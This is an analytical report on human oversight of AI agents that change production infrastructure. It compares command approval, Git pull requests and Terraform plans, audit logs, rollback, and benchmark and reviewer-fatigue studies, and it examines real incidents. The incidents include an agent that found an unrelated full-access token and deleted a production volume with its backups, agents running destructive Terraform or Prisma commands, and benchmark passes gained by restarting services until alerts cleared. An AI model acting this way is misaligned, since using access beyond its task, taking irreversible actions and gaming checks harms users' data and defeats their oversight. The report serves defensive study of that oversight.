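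Keeping desired states in one repository can force a person to choose between two agents' conflicting changes. For example, agent A's pull request might remove a machine's entry from a file while agent B's changes a line within that entry. Once someone merges either request, the version-control system reports a conflict in the other, and a person has to choose before a second change reaches production. If the agents use separate repositories, the system doesn't report the conflict. As Li and colleagues point out, a tool such as Terraform tracks only the changes made within its own workflow.

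In a shared repository, two changes can be incompatible even when they edit different lines. If the shop's cloud account allows ten more processors and two pull requests each add a six-processor server, both merge cleanly, but the cloud provider will refuse one of the servers.

Li and colleagues propose a layer called CloudWeaver between the agents and the cloud provider. It keeps a graph of the resources and their dependencies. Before it forwards a request, it locks whatever the request would affect and reserves any capacity it needs, so one agent can't delete a network while another is creating a server in it. Unrelated work can still proceed. If CloudWeaver holds a request back, it reports to the agent which resource is in dispute and what the other agent is trying to do.

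A test on Azure used six operations from three sessions. Two of the operations added separate sections to the same network, and Azure doesn't allow two such additions at once.

| Method | Time | Operations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| As many as possible at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

This is a single small trial by the system's own developers, and it tested scheduling more than judgement. It didn't test the case of the two agents with opposite plans for one machine, so we don't know whether an agent that learned of the other's goal would stop and ask a person or keep trying.

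## Which form leaves the better record and the easier way back?

When a change goes wrong, someone has to reconstruct what happened. Suppose the shop's database becomes overloaded during Friday's sale, and an engineer finds six copies of the web service where they remember three. The engineer needs to know who wanted the change, who approved it, what was executed, and what resulted. No single record contains all four answers, and where to look depends on what the reviewer approved.

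| Question | Command | Desired state | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the change? | The agent's transcript or a ticket, if either exists | The pull request's author and description | The pull request behind the plan, if there was one |
| Who approved it? | The log of the agent tool or proxy, if it keeps one | The review stored with the pull request | The service that ran Terraform, or no record if someone typed "yes" at a terminal |
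| What was executed? | The log of the cluster or cloud provider, usually under the credentials the agent used | The same log, usually under the reconciler's account | The same log, usually under the account that runs Terraform |
| What resulted? | The command's output and a fresh look at the system | The reconciler's status and a fresh look at the system | Terraform's state file and a fresh look at the system |

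Desired states do better on the first two questions, because a pull request keeps the proposal, discussion and approval together. Commands have an advantage on the third, because the engineer can compare the approved text directly with the logged call.

### What Git and the pull request prove

A Git commit contains a version of the files, an author, a date, a message and a reference to the previous commit. Git computes the commit's identifier from all of this, so nobody can alter an old commit without changing its identifier and those of all later commits. Someone with enough rights can still rewrite a branch's history, unless the hosting service forbids it.

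The author's name on a commit is weaker evidence, because Git copies it from a settings file. An agent working on an engineer's laptop often commits under the engineer's name. Signing commits with a cryptographic key helps only if the agent can't use the key.

The service that hosts the repository, such as GitHub, stores the approval separately from the commit. The approval proves that someone logged in to the reviewer's account approved the pull request at a certain time, but not that they read it. It also may not cover the merged version. Suppose the reviewer approves six copies at 10:00 and the agent changes the line to sixty at 10:05. Unless the repository's rules cancel approvals after new commits, the pull request still counts as approved.

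Git also can't show whether a change took effect in production. The merged file shows that the shop intended to run six copies, but the reconciler may have failed to apply it.

### What a log of commands proves

Kubernetes can keep an audit log of the requests that reach a cluster's API server. Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists the questions the log is meant to answer: what happened, when, who initiated it, on what, where it was observed, where it came from and where it was going. "Why" is not on the list. If the shop's agent ran the scale command with the credentials of an engineer called Maria, the entry might look like this, shortened:

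```
"requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-09-16T14:07:31Z",
"user":          { "username": "maria" },
"verb":          "patch",
"objectRef":     { "resource": "deployments", "subresource": "scale",
                   "namespace": "store", "name": "web" },
"requestObject": { "spec": { "replicas": 6 } }
```

The log is good evidence that the call was made, when it was made and which credentials were used. It doesn't show that an agent wrote the command, that the reason was a sale, or that Maria wanted three copies again on Sunday. The log can also include the name of the program that sent the request, but Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns against trusting this field because the sender fills it in.

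Even this much detail depends on settings. Kubernetes logs no audit events unless an administrator supplies a policy file. At the "Metadata" level, the entry would omit the last line, so the engineer would learn that Maria's account had scaled the service but not to what number. A cluster that sends its log to another server does so in batches by default, and in that mode it drops events when they arrive faster than it can send them.

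Amazon's equivalent is CloudTrail. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, an entry includes the caller's identity, the service, the requested action and the region. It doesn't include the reason for the action either. Li and colleagues argue that an operation loses its context when it reaches the provider as individual API calls, so their CloudWeaver would store a history of intentions with each resource.

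An accepted request doesn't prove the result, either. The cluster can accept a request for six copies and then fail to start the extra ones because its machines are full.

### From the log back to the approval

If the shop used Flux instead, Maria's name would not appear in the audit entry. The `user` would be Flux's own controller, and if the team had given Flux a restricted account to act under, that account would appear as `impersonatedUser`. Both fields would be the same no matter who wrote or approved the pull request.

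The commit identifier connects the two records. Flux stores the identifier of the last commit it applied successfully and a short history with times and outcomes. The engineer can therefore work backwards:

1. The audit log shows that Flux's account set the web service to six copies at 14:07 on Wednesday.
2. Flux's history shows that it applied commit `4f2c91…` at 14:07.
3. Git shows that this commit changed the line from three to six.
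4. The pull request that contained the commit shows that the agent's account proposed it and who approved it.

The second step works only for a while, because Flux keeps five entries. It also combines repeated runs that apply the same files with the same outcome. An example entry in its documentation covers 120 runs over a month. If Flux had reversed a colleague's manual change in that month, the reversal would have no entry of its own. A team that wants to investigate older changes must copy Flux's events to permanent storage. Flux can also report a run's outcome to the hosting service, which attaches it to the commit.

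The second step matches by time, which becomes ambiguous if several changes happen together. Including the commit identifier in the request would be more reliable. A file can't contain the identifier of its own commit, because adding it would change the identifier. But a pipeline that generates the final files from templates can write the templates' commit identifier into every object, and an audit log that records request contents will then include it.

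On Amazon's cloud, programs such as Terraform usually get temporary credentials for one session by taking on a role, a set of permissions that many people and programs can share. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows that log entries for actions in that session contain the role and the session's name. If every Terraform run uses the same role and session name, the entry for a deleted database doesn't identify the run that deleted it.

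A team can attach more information when a session starts. A 2024 version of *configure aws credentials*, which gives GitHub's automation access to AWS, tags each session with the repository, the branch, the commit and the GitHub account that triggered the run. That account may belong to whoever merged the change rather than to the reviewer. AWS includes session tags in CloudTrail. If the session takes on a second role, AWS drops the tags unless the team has marked them to carry over.

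A field called source identity, meant to identify the person or application behind a session, is more durable. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change it during the session and that it stays in place when one role takes on another. AWS doesn't check that the value is true, so the shop needs a policy that fixes the permitted value. Otherwise, the shop's agent could enter "maria". CloudTrail also doesn't record the source identity when an AWS service acts on someone's behalf.

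### What the agent's transcript adds

An agent's transcript usually contains the user's request, the files and outputs the agent read, the commands it proposed and the results, so it can fill the gap in the audit log. If Maria wrote "get us ready for Friday's sale, and go back to three on Sunday", the transcript shows why she wanted the change and when it should end, neither of which was in the command.

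The transcript also lets an investigator check what information the agent had. Suppose the agent wrote that it deleted the image-resizing service because nobody used it. The transcript would show whether the agent had some basis for that claim, such as having looked at a month of traffic and found none, or had guessed without looking at any traffic.

An agent's explanation of its actions is weaker evidence than the actions themselves and their outputs. When someone asks a language model why it did something, it generates an answer from the text it has been given, including its own earlier commands, because it has no separate record of what caused the action. It can give a sensible reason that had no influence on the action, and the wording of the question can affect which reason it gives. A reason written before the action is more useful because the agent couldn't fit it to the outcome, but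 it may still omit what influenced the action.

This weakness also affects Git. If an agent writes the commit message and the pull request's description, the reason recorded in the repository is the agent's own account. The reviewer's approval shows that a person accepted the proposal, possibly because of that account, but not that the account is true.

Someone also has to protect the transcript. If it is a file on the machine where the agent runs commands, the agent may be able to edit or delete it. The provider's log is safer if the agent's credentials don't let it change the log or turn off logging.

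### Changes made outside the repository

Some changes have no commit. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* reports interviews with a major cloud provider about why engineers bypass their description files. They do so to fix an outage quickly, to try settings without writing and deploying code for each attempt, or to turn on extra logging while they look for a fault. These changes are often valid, but the files drift from the running system because nobody adds the changes to them afterwards.

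Suppose an engineer uses Amazon's web console to add two servers during the sale. Terraform's plan doesn't show them, because they are in neither the files nor the state file. CloudTrail does have a record of them, and NSync works from it in three stages:

1. **Filtering.** NSync removes requests that only read data, keeps just the successful attempt from a series of retries, and discards details such as request numbers.
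2. **Finding the lasting change.** A language model labels each remaining call as create, delete, update, attach or detach. Fixed rules then combine the calls for each resource. If the engineer created a server, changed its settings twice, and attached, detached and reattached a disk, what remains is one new server with one attached disk. The rules don't rely on the order of the log, because CloudTrail can deliver events out of order.
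3. **Editing the files.** An agent edits the Terraform code and checks it with a report of the differences that remain. It then reviews its own edits for anything unnecessary. It can't test the result by applying it, since that would alter the live system.

After a successful run, NSync can save notes about the project for next time, such as how a certain setting is written in Terraform.

NSync's developers tested it on 372 cases in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources. They took most of the changes from Amazon's runbooks for routine tasks, such as turning on monitoring for virtual machines. Each case's log contained 90 to 3,920 events, of which only eight to ten on average changed anything. An edit counted as correct if Terraform then had nothing left to do except start managing the new resources. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

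| Agent | Correct at the first attempt | At least one of three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| General agent with file and shell tools | 49% | 71% |
| NSync without saved notes | 76% | 95% |
| NSync | 80% | 97% |

The first column is closer to what a team would experience, because the developers picked out a successful attempt using the correct answer, which a team would not have. The general agent sometimes made a mistake that matters especially to an approver. It concluded that applying the old files would fix the drift, which would have undone the engineer's work. Terraform's plan makes this mistake more likely, because it shows changes that would reverse whatever differs from the files.

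The test was also tidier than an outage would be. The developers wanted a known answer, so they made the changes by applying altered Terraform files. As a result, the logs didn't contain an engineer's false starts in a web console.

NSync's second stage, which its developers call "intent identification", identifies the lasting change to the infrastructure, not the reason for it. NSync treats every change as one the team wants to keep, and its developers leave the problem of identifying changes that should be reversed to future work. If the engineer meant to remove the two servers on Monday, NSync would still add them to the files. Someone reviewing its edit as a pull request could ask whether the servers should stay, but by then they would have been running for days without approval. Sorting drift by severity, as Bhagvanthakur's tool does, helps a team decide what to look at first, but not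 what to keep.

### Going back to three copies

After the sale, the shop wants three copies again. If the agent made the change by command, the inverse is easy:

```
kubectl scale --replicas=3 deployment/web
```

But the original command, `--replicas=6`, doesn't contain the old number, and neither does the audit entry above, so someone has to find it elsewhere. Reversing the script that adds three copies doesn't require the old number, because a script that removes three will undo it as long as nobody else has changed the number.

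No fixed command can always undo an idempotent command that changes something. Suppose a fixed command d always undoes c, so that d(c(s)) = s for every state s. If c is idempotent, then c(c(s)) = c(s), and applying d to both sides gives c(s) = s, so c never changes anything. Idempotent commands are the safest to retry, but undoing their changes requires a record of the earlier state.

Git keeps such a record automatically. The commit shows that the line changed from three to six, and `git revert` creates a new commit that changes it back. The team can review and merge this like any other change, and the history includes both decisions. If a later pull request has changed the six to eight, Git reports a conflict and a person has to choose the number.

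A revert restores the previous description, which may differ from the previous actual state. If a colleague had raised the number to five by hand just before the agent's change, reverting would give the shop three copies, not five. A revert can also leave additions running. If the agent's pull request had also added a cache, a store of frequently used pages, for the sale, the revert would remove the cache's description, but the cache would keep running because Argo CD has pruning off by default.

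Going back through Git takes longer than running a command, because somebody has to merge the revert and the reconciler has to fetch it. Flux lets an engineer trigger the fetch instead of waiting for the next interval. In an emergency, the engineer could run the scale command first, but would have to suspend Flux to stop it from restoring the approved six replicas. Argo CD can roll an application back to an earlier version, but not while automatic sync is on. In that case, the team has to revert the commit or turn automatic sync off.

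Neither route reverses effects outside the system. Suppose a faulty version of the web service emailed the wrong discount code to 10,000 customers. Reverting the commit prevents further emails, but customers still have the code, and some may already have used it.

### Getting the database back

The database is much harder to restore. Suppose nobody notices that the plan for `storage_encrypted = true` replaces the shop's database, and Terraform deletes it and creates an empty one. The web service recreates its tables and starts taking new orders. That evening, someone reverts the commit and applies the result.

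| Time | Encryption line in the file | Database | Orders in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:50, before the change | absent | first, unencrypted | 80,000 |
| 12:30, after the change | present | second, encrypted | 0 |
| 18:00, before the revert | present | second, encrypted | 150 |
| 18:40, after the revert | absent | third, unencrypted | 0 |

The revert restores the file exactly but makes the data loss worse. Removing the line turns encryption off in the file, and RDS can't turn encryption on or off for an existing database. Terraform therefore replaces the database a second time, and the afternoon's 150 orders are lost too. The plan for the revert would show this replacement, but a team in a hurry may assume that reverting is safe.

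The shop needs a copy of the data. If Terraform took a final snapshot before deleting the first database, that snapshot contains all 80,000 orders. If the file contained `skip_final_snapshot = true`, the shop has to rely on older copies, but by default RDS deletes a database's automatic backups along with the database. If an engineer made the newest surviving snapshot at 03:00, it doesn't include the orders from that morning.

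The better repair leaves the encryption line in place. The team restores the orders through an encrypted copy of the snapshot, as it should have done originally, and updates the web service and Terraform's state file to use the restored database. It then has to add the 150 orders from the second database. Because that database started empty, it may have numbered orders from one again, so two customers can hold confirmation emails with the same order number. A person has to decide which order gets a new number.

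The shop would face the same repair if the agent had deleted the database by command, because a command to create the database again would produce an empty one. A named operation could provide a way back by taking a snapshot, restoring it to a temporary database as a test, and only then asking for approval to delete the original. The request could include the snapshot's identifier and the number of orders in the restored copy, so the reviewer could compare that count with the live database's before approving the deletion.

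## What has been measured about agents and reviewers?

The protection an approval gives depends on how often agents propose bad changes and how often reviewers notice them. Researchers have some measurements of both rates, but rarely for the same changes.

### Commands against Terraform in 2025

The only direct comparison of the two forms on cloud infrastructure used models that are now several generations old. In June 2025, Yang and colleagues gave their four prototype agents tasks on Azure virtual machines. The web portal agent ran on GPT-4o, and the other three ran on a version of GPT-4 tuned for Azure.

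In separate tasks, the agents had to create one machine, three machines on a shared network, and three machines behind a load balancer, with eight differently worded trials of each task. They then attempted three updates (attaching a disk, turning on boot diagnostics and changing a machine from "standard" to "spot") and five monitoring tasks, such as finding a machine's address. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

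| Task | Command line | Terraform | Python library | Web portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Updates | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Monitoring | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

Terraform did worst on updates overall, apparently because its record of existing resources was too long for the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. An update has to fit those resources. Yang and colleagues expected longer windows to help.

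However, the Terraform agent did best on the change to "spot", because Terraform performed the deletion that the file doesn't show. The other agents failed when they tried to save the machine's disk image.

Terraform's poor result on monitoring is weak evidence about approval, because few teams would ask an agent to investigate through Terraform. Looking up a machine's disks took eight steps through Terraform and one by command.

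The gap on updates may also be due to a single task. There were only three update tasks, and one and two successes would give the rates of 0.33 and 0.67. The study also measured only task completion, so it doesn't show how much damage the failed attempts would have done in production.

### What 2026 tests add

More recent tests use stronger models and harder problems, but most give the agent only one way of making changes. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 failures in live Kubernetes clusters and had agents diagnose and repair them with kubectl commands. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 did best, getting both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7 per cent of runs. That fell to 53.7 per cent when the researchers added minor disturbances unrelated to the fault.

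The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting a repair, so a team that required approval for every command would make its reviewers answer that many prompts before anything changed. When an agent's diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired the system in 22 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. With Sonnet 4.6 and no added disturbances, Stratus, an agent specialised in operations, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. Someone approving each attempt would therefore have had about twice as many to judge when the diagnosis was wrong.

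Scores on some earlier tests may overstate how well agents repair systems. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent could pass eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark for operations agents, by restarting programs until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on overlapping faults, with about sixty in each run. An agent earned a third of the credit for a fault by linking it to the right alerts, a third by locating its cause and a third by repairing it. It lost half its total score if it attempted a forbidden operation. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and repairs were rare. The test removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. No person had to approve the repairs, but in a setting like this a reviewer who took ten minutes to answer would often have been too late.

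Tests of description files show a different weakness. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4 scored 86.6 per cent on Python tasks and 19.36 per cent on Terraform tasks. Newer models write valid files much more reliably, but valid files can still be faulty. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), researchers had models from three families repair 70 faulty Terraform and Kubernetes files. Every repair had valid syntax, but when the models had one attempt, only 32 to 50 per cent of repairs removed the fault without introducing another. A passing syntax check should therefore not reassure the reviewer of a pull request.

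| Study | How agents made changes | Main result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Commands, Python, Terraform, web portal | See the table above | Commands with desired states |
| Clark and colleagues | kubectl commands | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired | Agents and models |
| Tian and colleagues | A fixed set of tools, including restarts, rollbacks and code patches | 41.3 points out of 100 | Agents and models |
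| *IaC-Guard-V* | Edits to description files | 32–50% passed all checks | Models and repair strategies |
| *AliyunConsoleAgent* (2026) | Alibaba Cloud's web portal | 76% completed | No other interface |

The percentages don't rank the interfaces, since repairing a failing cluster is much harder than creating a virtual machine.

Two other studies compare methods within one form. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compares an ordinary command line with tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. On the one software task tested, each interface failed in three of 19 runs in the main comparison. The scaffolding, the program that runs the model in a loop, mattered more, with cost differences between 5-fold and 28-fold. Agents also often ignored their assigned interface. Only six of 21 runs used the attached tools exclusively,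 so a researcher comparing interfaces has to check which one the agent used.

How an agent edits a desired-state file affects whether the result is correct. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, Claude Sonnet 5 was usually right when it rewrote the whole file. When it wrote only a diff, a tolerant patching tool could apply 96 per cent of the diffs, but 14 per cent of the applied diffs produced a wrong file with no error message. About 80 of the 83 tasks involved the same file, so the exact rates may not carry over to other repositories.

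None of these studies repeats the comparison of commands with Terraform. The test of NSync does not either, because every agent in it edited Terraform files. So it is still unclear whether longer context windows have closed the gap on updates.

### What a 97 per cent acceptance rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users accept 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic gave the figure when explaining why a classifier, rather than the user, would review most actions by default. It considers the figure a sign that many people click without reading, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

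The acceptance rate alone can't show this. Let p be the share of prompts that deserve a no, d the share of those that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer rejects anyway. The acceptance rate is then

1 − pd − (1 − p)f

and very different reviewers can produce the same number. The table shows three invented ones, each with 1,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Bad commands shown | Bad commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | Accepted |
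|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Misses every bad command, sometimes says no to change the task | 30 | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Reads everything, works with a better agent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |

Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which are written proposals for how to carry out a task, not Terraform plans. One possible reason is that people read plans more carefully. But a proposal also contains many choices, and a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another method.

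The 97 per cent figure also covers only the prompts that people still see. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point skipped all permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Measuring d requires planting commands that reviewers should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

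That is far stronger evidence of inattention than the acceptance rate, but it probably overstates the problem in production because the testers had no systems of their own at stake, unlike an engineer approving a change to their employer's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and its article omits how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands.

Detection was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue would explain this, but the testers who got through fifty prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Either way, a team that splits the upgrade of ten servers into forty prompts shouldn't count on the fortieth answer being as careful as the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

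### More pull requests for each reviewer

Pull requests interrupt people less often than prompts to approve commands, but agents produce a lot of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

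| Measure | Before | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

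To estimate how much of the growth came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

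Quality didn't obviously fall with less human review. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss an outage or a defect that surfaced months later. A reviewer who approved without commenting may have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add. The study covers software in general, and people may look harder at changes that affect the production database.

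Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, come closer to that case. They examined 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in popular public repositories, and selected those that changed both a program and the files used to build, test or deploy it. Between 43.1 and 56.2 per cent of the agents' pull requests in this group, depending on the dataset, merged without review by another person. These merged in a median time of under 31 minutes, while those that were reviewed typically took between 16 and 50 hours.

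Among contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of a human review were 63.7 per cent lower for agents than for people. A drop of that size would turn a 72 per cent chance of review into about 48 per cent. The data cover agents from 2025, and one of the two datasets had lost nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests. A developer who ran an agent may also have read its change before merging it, which would not be recorded as a review. Still, a GitOps team can't assume that a second person has looked at a pull request unless the repository requires it.

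### Testing commands, diffs and plans on the same reviewers

None of these studies had people judge the same infrastructure change as commands, as a file diff and as a plan. Anthropic's testers saw only commands, and the figures on pull requests don't include how many planted faults reviewers caught. The arguments about which form is easier to judge, including those about long template output and hidden replacements, therefore rest on examples.

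An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would prepare forty realistic changes to a system like the shop's and plant a fault in four of them. They would present each change as commands, as a diff, as a plan, and as a diff with its plan, which many teams use in practice. The agent's written explanation would be the same in all four forms. Each reviewer would see each change only once, because someone who had read "must be replaced" in a plan would recognise the fault in the diff. Across the group, each change would appear equally often in each form.

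The choice of faults could decide the result. A plan shows that a database will be replaced and a diff usually doesn't, so a test made up of replacements would favour plans. A test made up of renamed columns would favour commands, because reviewers can see `DROP COLUMN`. An error such as sixty copies instead of six is equally visible in plans, diffs and commands. The researchers should draw the faults from records of real incidents and report the results for each type separately.

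They would then measure three things for each form: the share of faulty changes that reviewers reject for the right reason, the share of sound changes they reject, and the time they take. Detection alone would reward a reviewer who rejects everything. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 changes are faulty, and two forms give these results:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faults caught | Sound changes rejected |
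|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 80% | 30% | 8 of 10 | 297 of 990 |
| Form B | 70% | 5% | 7 of 10 | about 50 of 990 |

Form A catches one more fault but sends back almost 250 additional sound changes, each of which takes up somebody's time. That might be worthwhile if the fault would delete a database, but hardly if it would show the wrong banner image.

The experiment is feasible. Researchers would need about 170 judgements of faulty changes in each form to distinguish a 50 per cent detection rate from a 65 per cent one, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference. If each reviewer sees one fault in each form, that takes about 170 people, far fewer than Anthropic recruited, though they would have to be engineers who know Kubernetes and Terraform. One fault in ten changes is also much more than most reviewers see at work, and people who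 find faults regularly tend to keep looking for them. Testing a second group with one fault in a hundred changes would show how well reviewers detect faults when they are rare.

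## What do cases of deleted production systems show?

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence about approvals in real systems comes from people who lost a production system and wrote about it. Several accounts are detailed enough for us to work out what a person approved, what they could see at the time, and what they would have seen with a different unit of approval.

### One command and two state files

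DataTalks.Club's course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. Late on 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the whole production system behind it. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He gave further details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

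Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to give it a separate Terraform project, but he added it to the course platform's project so that the two could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. A Terraform command meant for the new site could then also affect the course platform.

Grigorev had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to build the whole platform again. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, but he had expected five or six. He noticed the number, but he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, and the agent was already applying the plan while he thought about it. By the time he cancelled the run, Terraform had created some duplicate resources.

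The plan had therefore revealed the missing state file before any harm was done. If Terraform had waited for approval, Grigorev could have investigated the puzzling number without having anything to clean up.

The cleanup caused the loss. Grigorev told Claude to leave production alone, delete only the duplicates and show him the list first. Claude began deleting them through Amazon's command line. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder from his old computer, including its state file, and pointed Claude to the archive so that it could compare the new resources with the recorded ones. Claude unpacked the archive into its working folder. He didn't notice that this replaced that evening's state file with the old one, which listed the production system.

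Claude then proposed `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. In his post, Grigorev says this looked logical and he didn't stop it. In the interview, he describes agreeing to it. Either way, the state file appeared in neither the command he accepted nor the reason for it.

| State file in the folder | Command | What Terraform destroys |
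|---|---|---|
| The one from that evening | `terraform destroy` | The remaining duplicates |
| The one from the archive | `terraform destroy` | The production database, network, servers and load balancers |

The agent's reason was sound until it unpacked the archive.

In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's usual request for confirmation. The list of resources to destroy would have included the database, but that alone might not have alarmed him. Terraform had begun duplicating the entire platform, and a duplicate database would have had the same name in the files as the original. The length of the list would have been a better clue, because he would have expected only a few leftovers after the command-line deletions, and the list would probably have contained nearly a hundred resources.

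A pull request wouldn't have helped, because nobody changed a description. The files still specified a database after Terraform had destroyed it.

Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but deleting the database had deleted its automated snapshots too. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10 per cent to his Amazon bill, and support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account. They restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table, which held students' answers, contained 1,943,200 rows.

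Grigorev's agents no longer execute Terraform commands. He generates a plan, reviews it and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, an automated job restores a backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works. He told Rootly that a team should have separate accounts for development and production, but that a pipeline in which he approved his own changes would be overkill for one person.

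### A deletion that nobody approved

Grigorev saw the command, but Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes a case in which no person approved anything. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

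The code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task in PocketOS's test environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found an API token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the company's whole account. The agent sent Railway a request containing this instruction:

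```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway's software deleted the production volume along with the backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation.

A reviewer shown this command couldn't have told from the identifier whether the volume belonged to production, but could have rejected the command anyway because the task didn't call for deleting anything. Approving commands would have worked rather well here, if the agent had been unable to act without approval. Railway also offers "staged changes", which collect edits into a diff for someone to review before they take effect. The agent's direct request bypassed that review, and would also have bypassed a company rule that every change needs a pull request. The choice between approving commands, desired states or plans made no difference while a token with full access was stored on the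 disk.

A narrower token or a slower deletion would have helped. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be restricted. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that customers couldn't easily see which to choose. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, while a deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had run into this difference before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains it to someone whose volume had disappeared on 13 April. After the loss at PocketOS, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

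Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry dated 27 April, lists "significant data loss". Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that data from the past few months could not be fully recovered.

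Those reports match Crane's first account, which predates the recovery of the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that the customer is running again "with all their data". The API call had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps copies off-site for disasters. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane confirming that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to the article. Full recovery is the better-supported version because the host and the customer agree, although neither published a record count that would let others check it. Even if all the data was recovered, the customer still lost a weekend.

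### A preview that emptied a database

Damage can also happen before there is a change to approve. In July 2026, a Reddit user reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. *Incident 1676* (AI Incident Database, 2026) dates the loss to 28 July, and *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed summary in Russian. The developer had connected the agent to the production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure without asking, in effect approving every command in advance.

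The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma is a tool that keeps a database's tables in line with a description in the program's code. For some comparisons, it empties a disposable "shadow" database and replays all earlier migrations in it. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma wiped all 22 production tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of migrations. Prisma did not recreate two tables that the folder didn't describe, one for blog posts and one for access keys. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

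Running "migrate diff" emptied the database before it showed the differences, so a reviewer who insisted on seeing them before approving any change would have seen them too late. Reviewing the command first would have given the reviewer a chance to prevent the loss, but only if they knew what a shadow database is, because "migrate diff" sounds harmless. A team could easily include it in a list of read-only commands for its agent.

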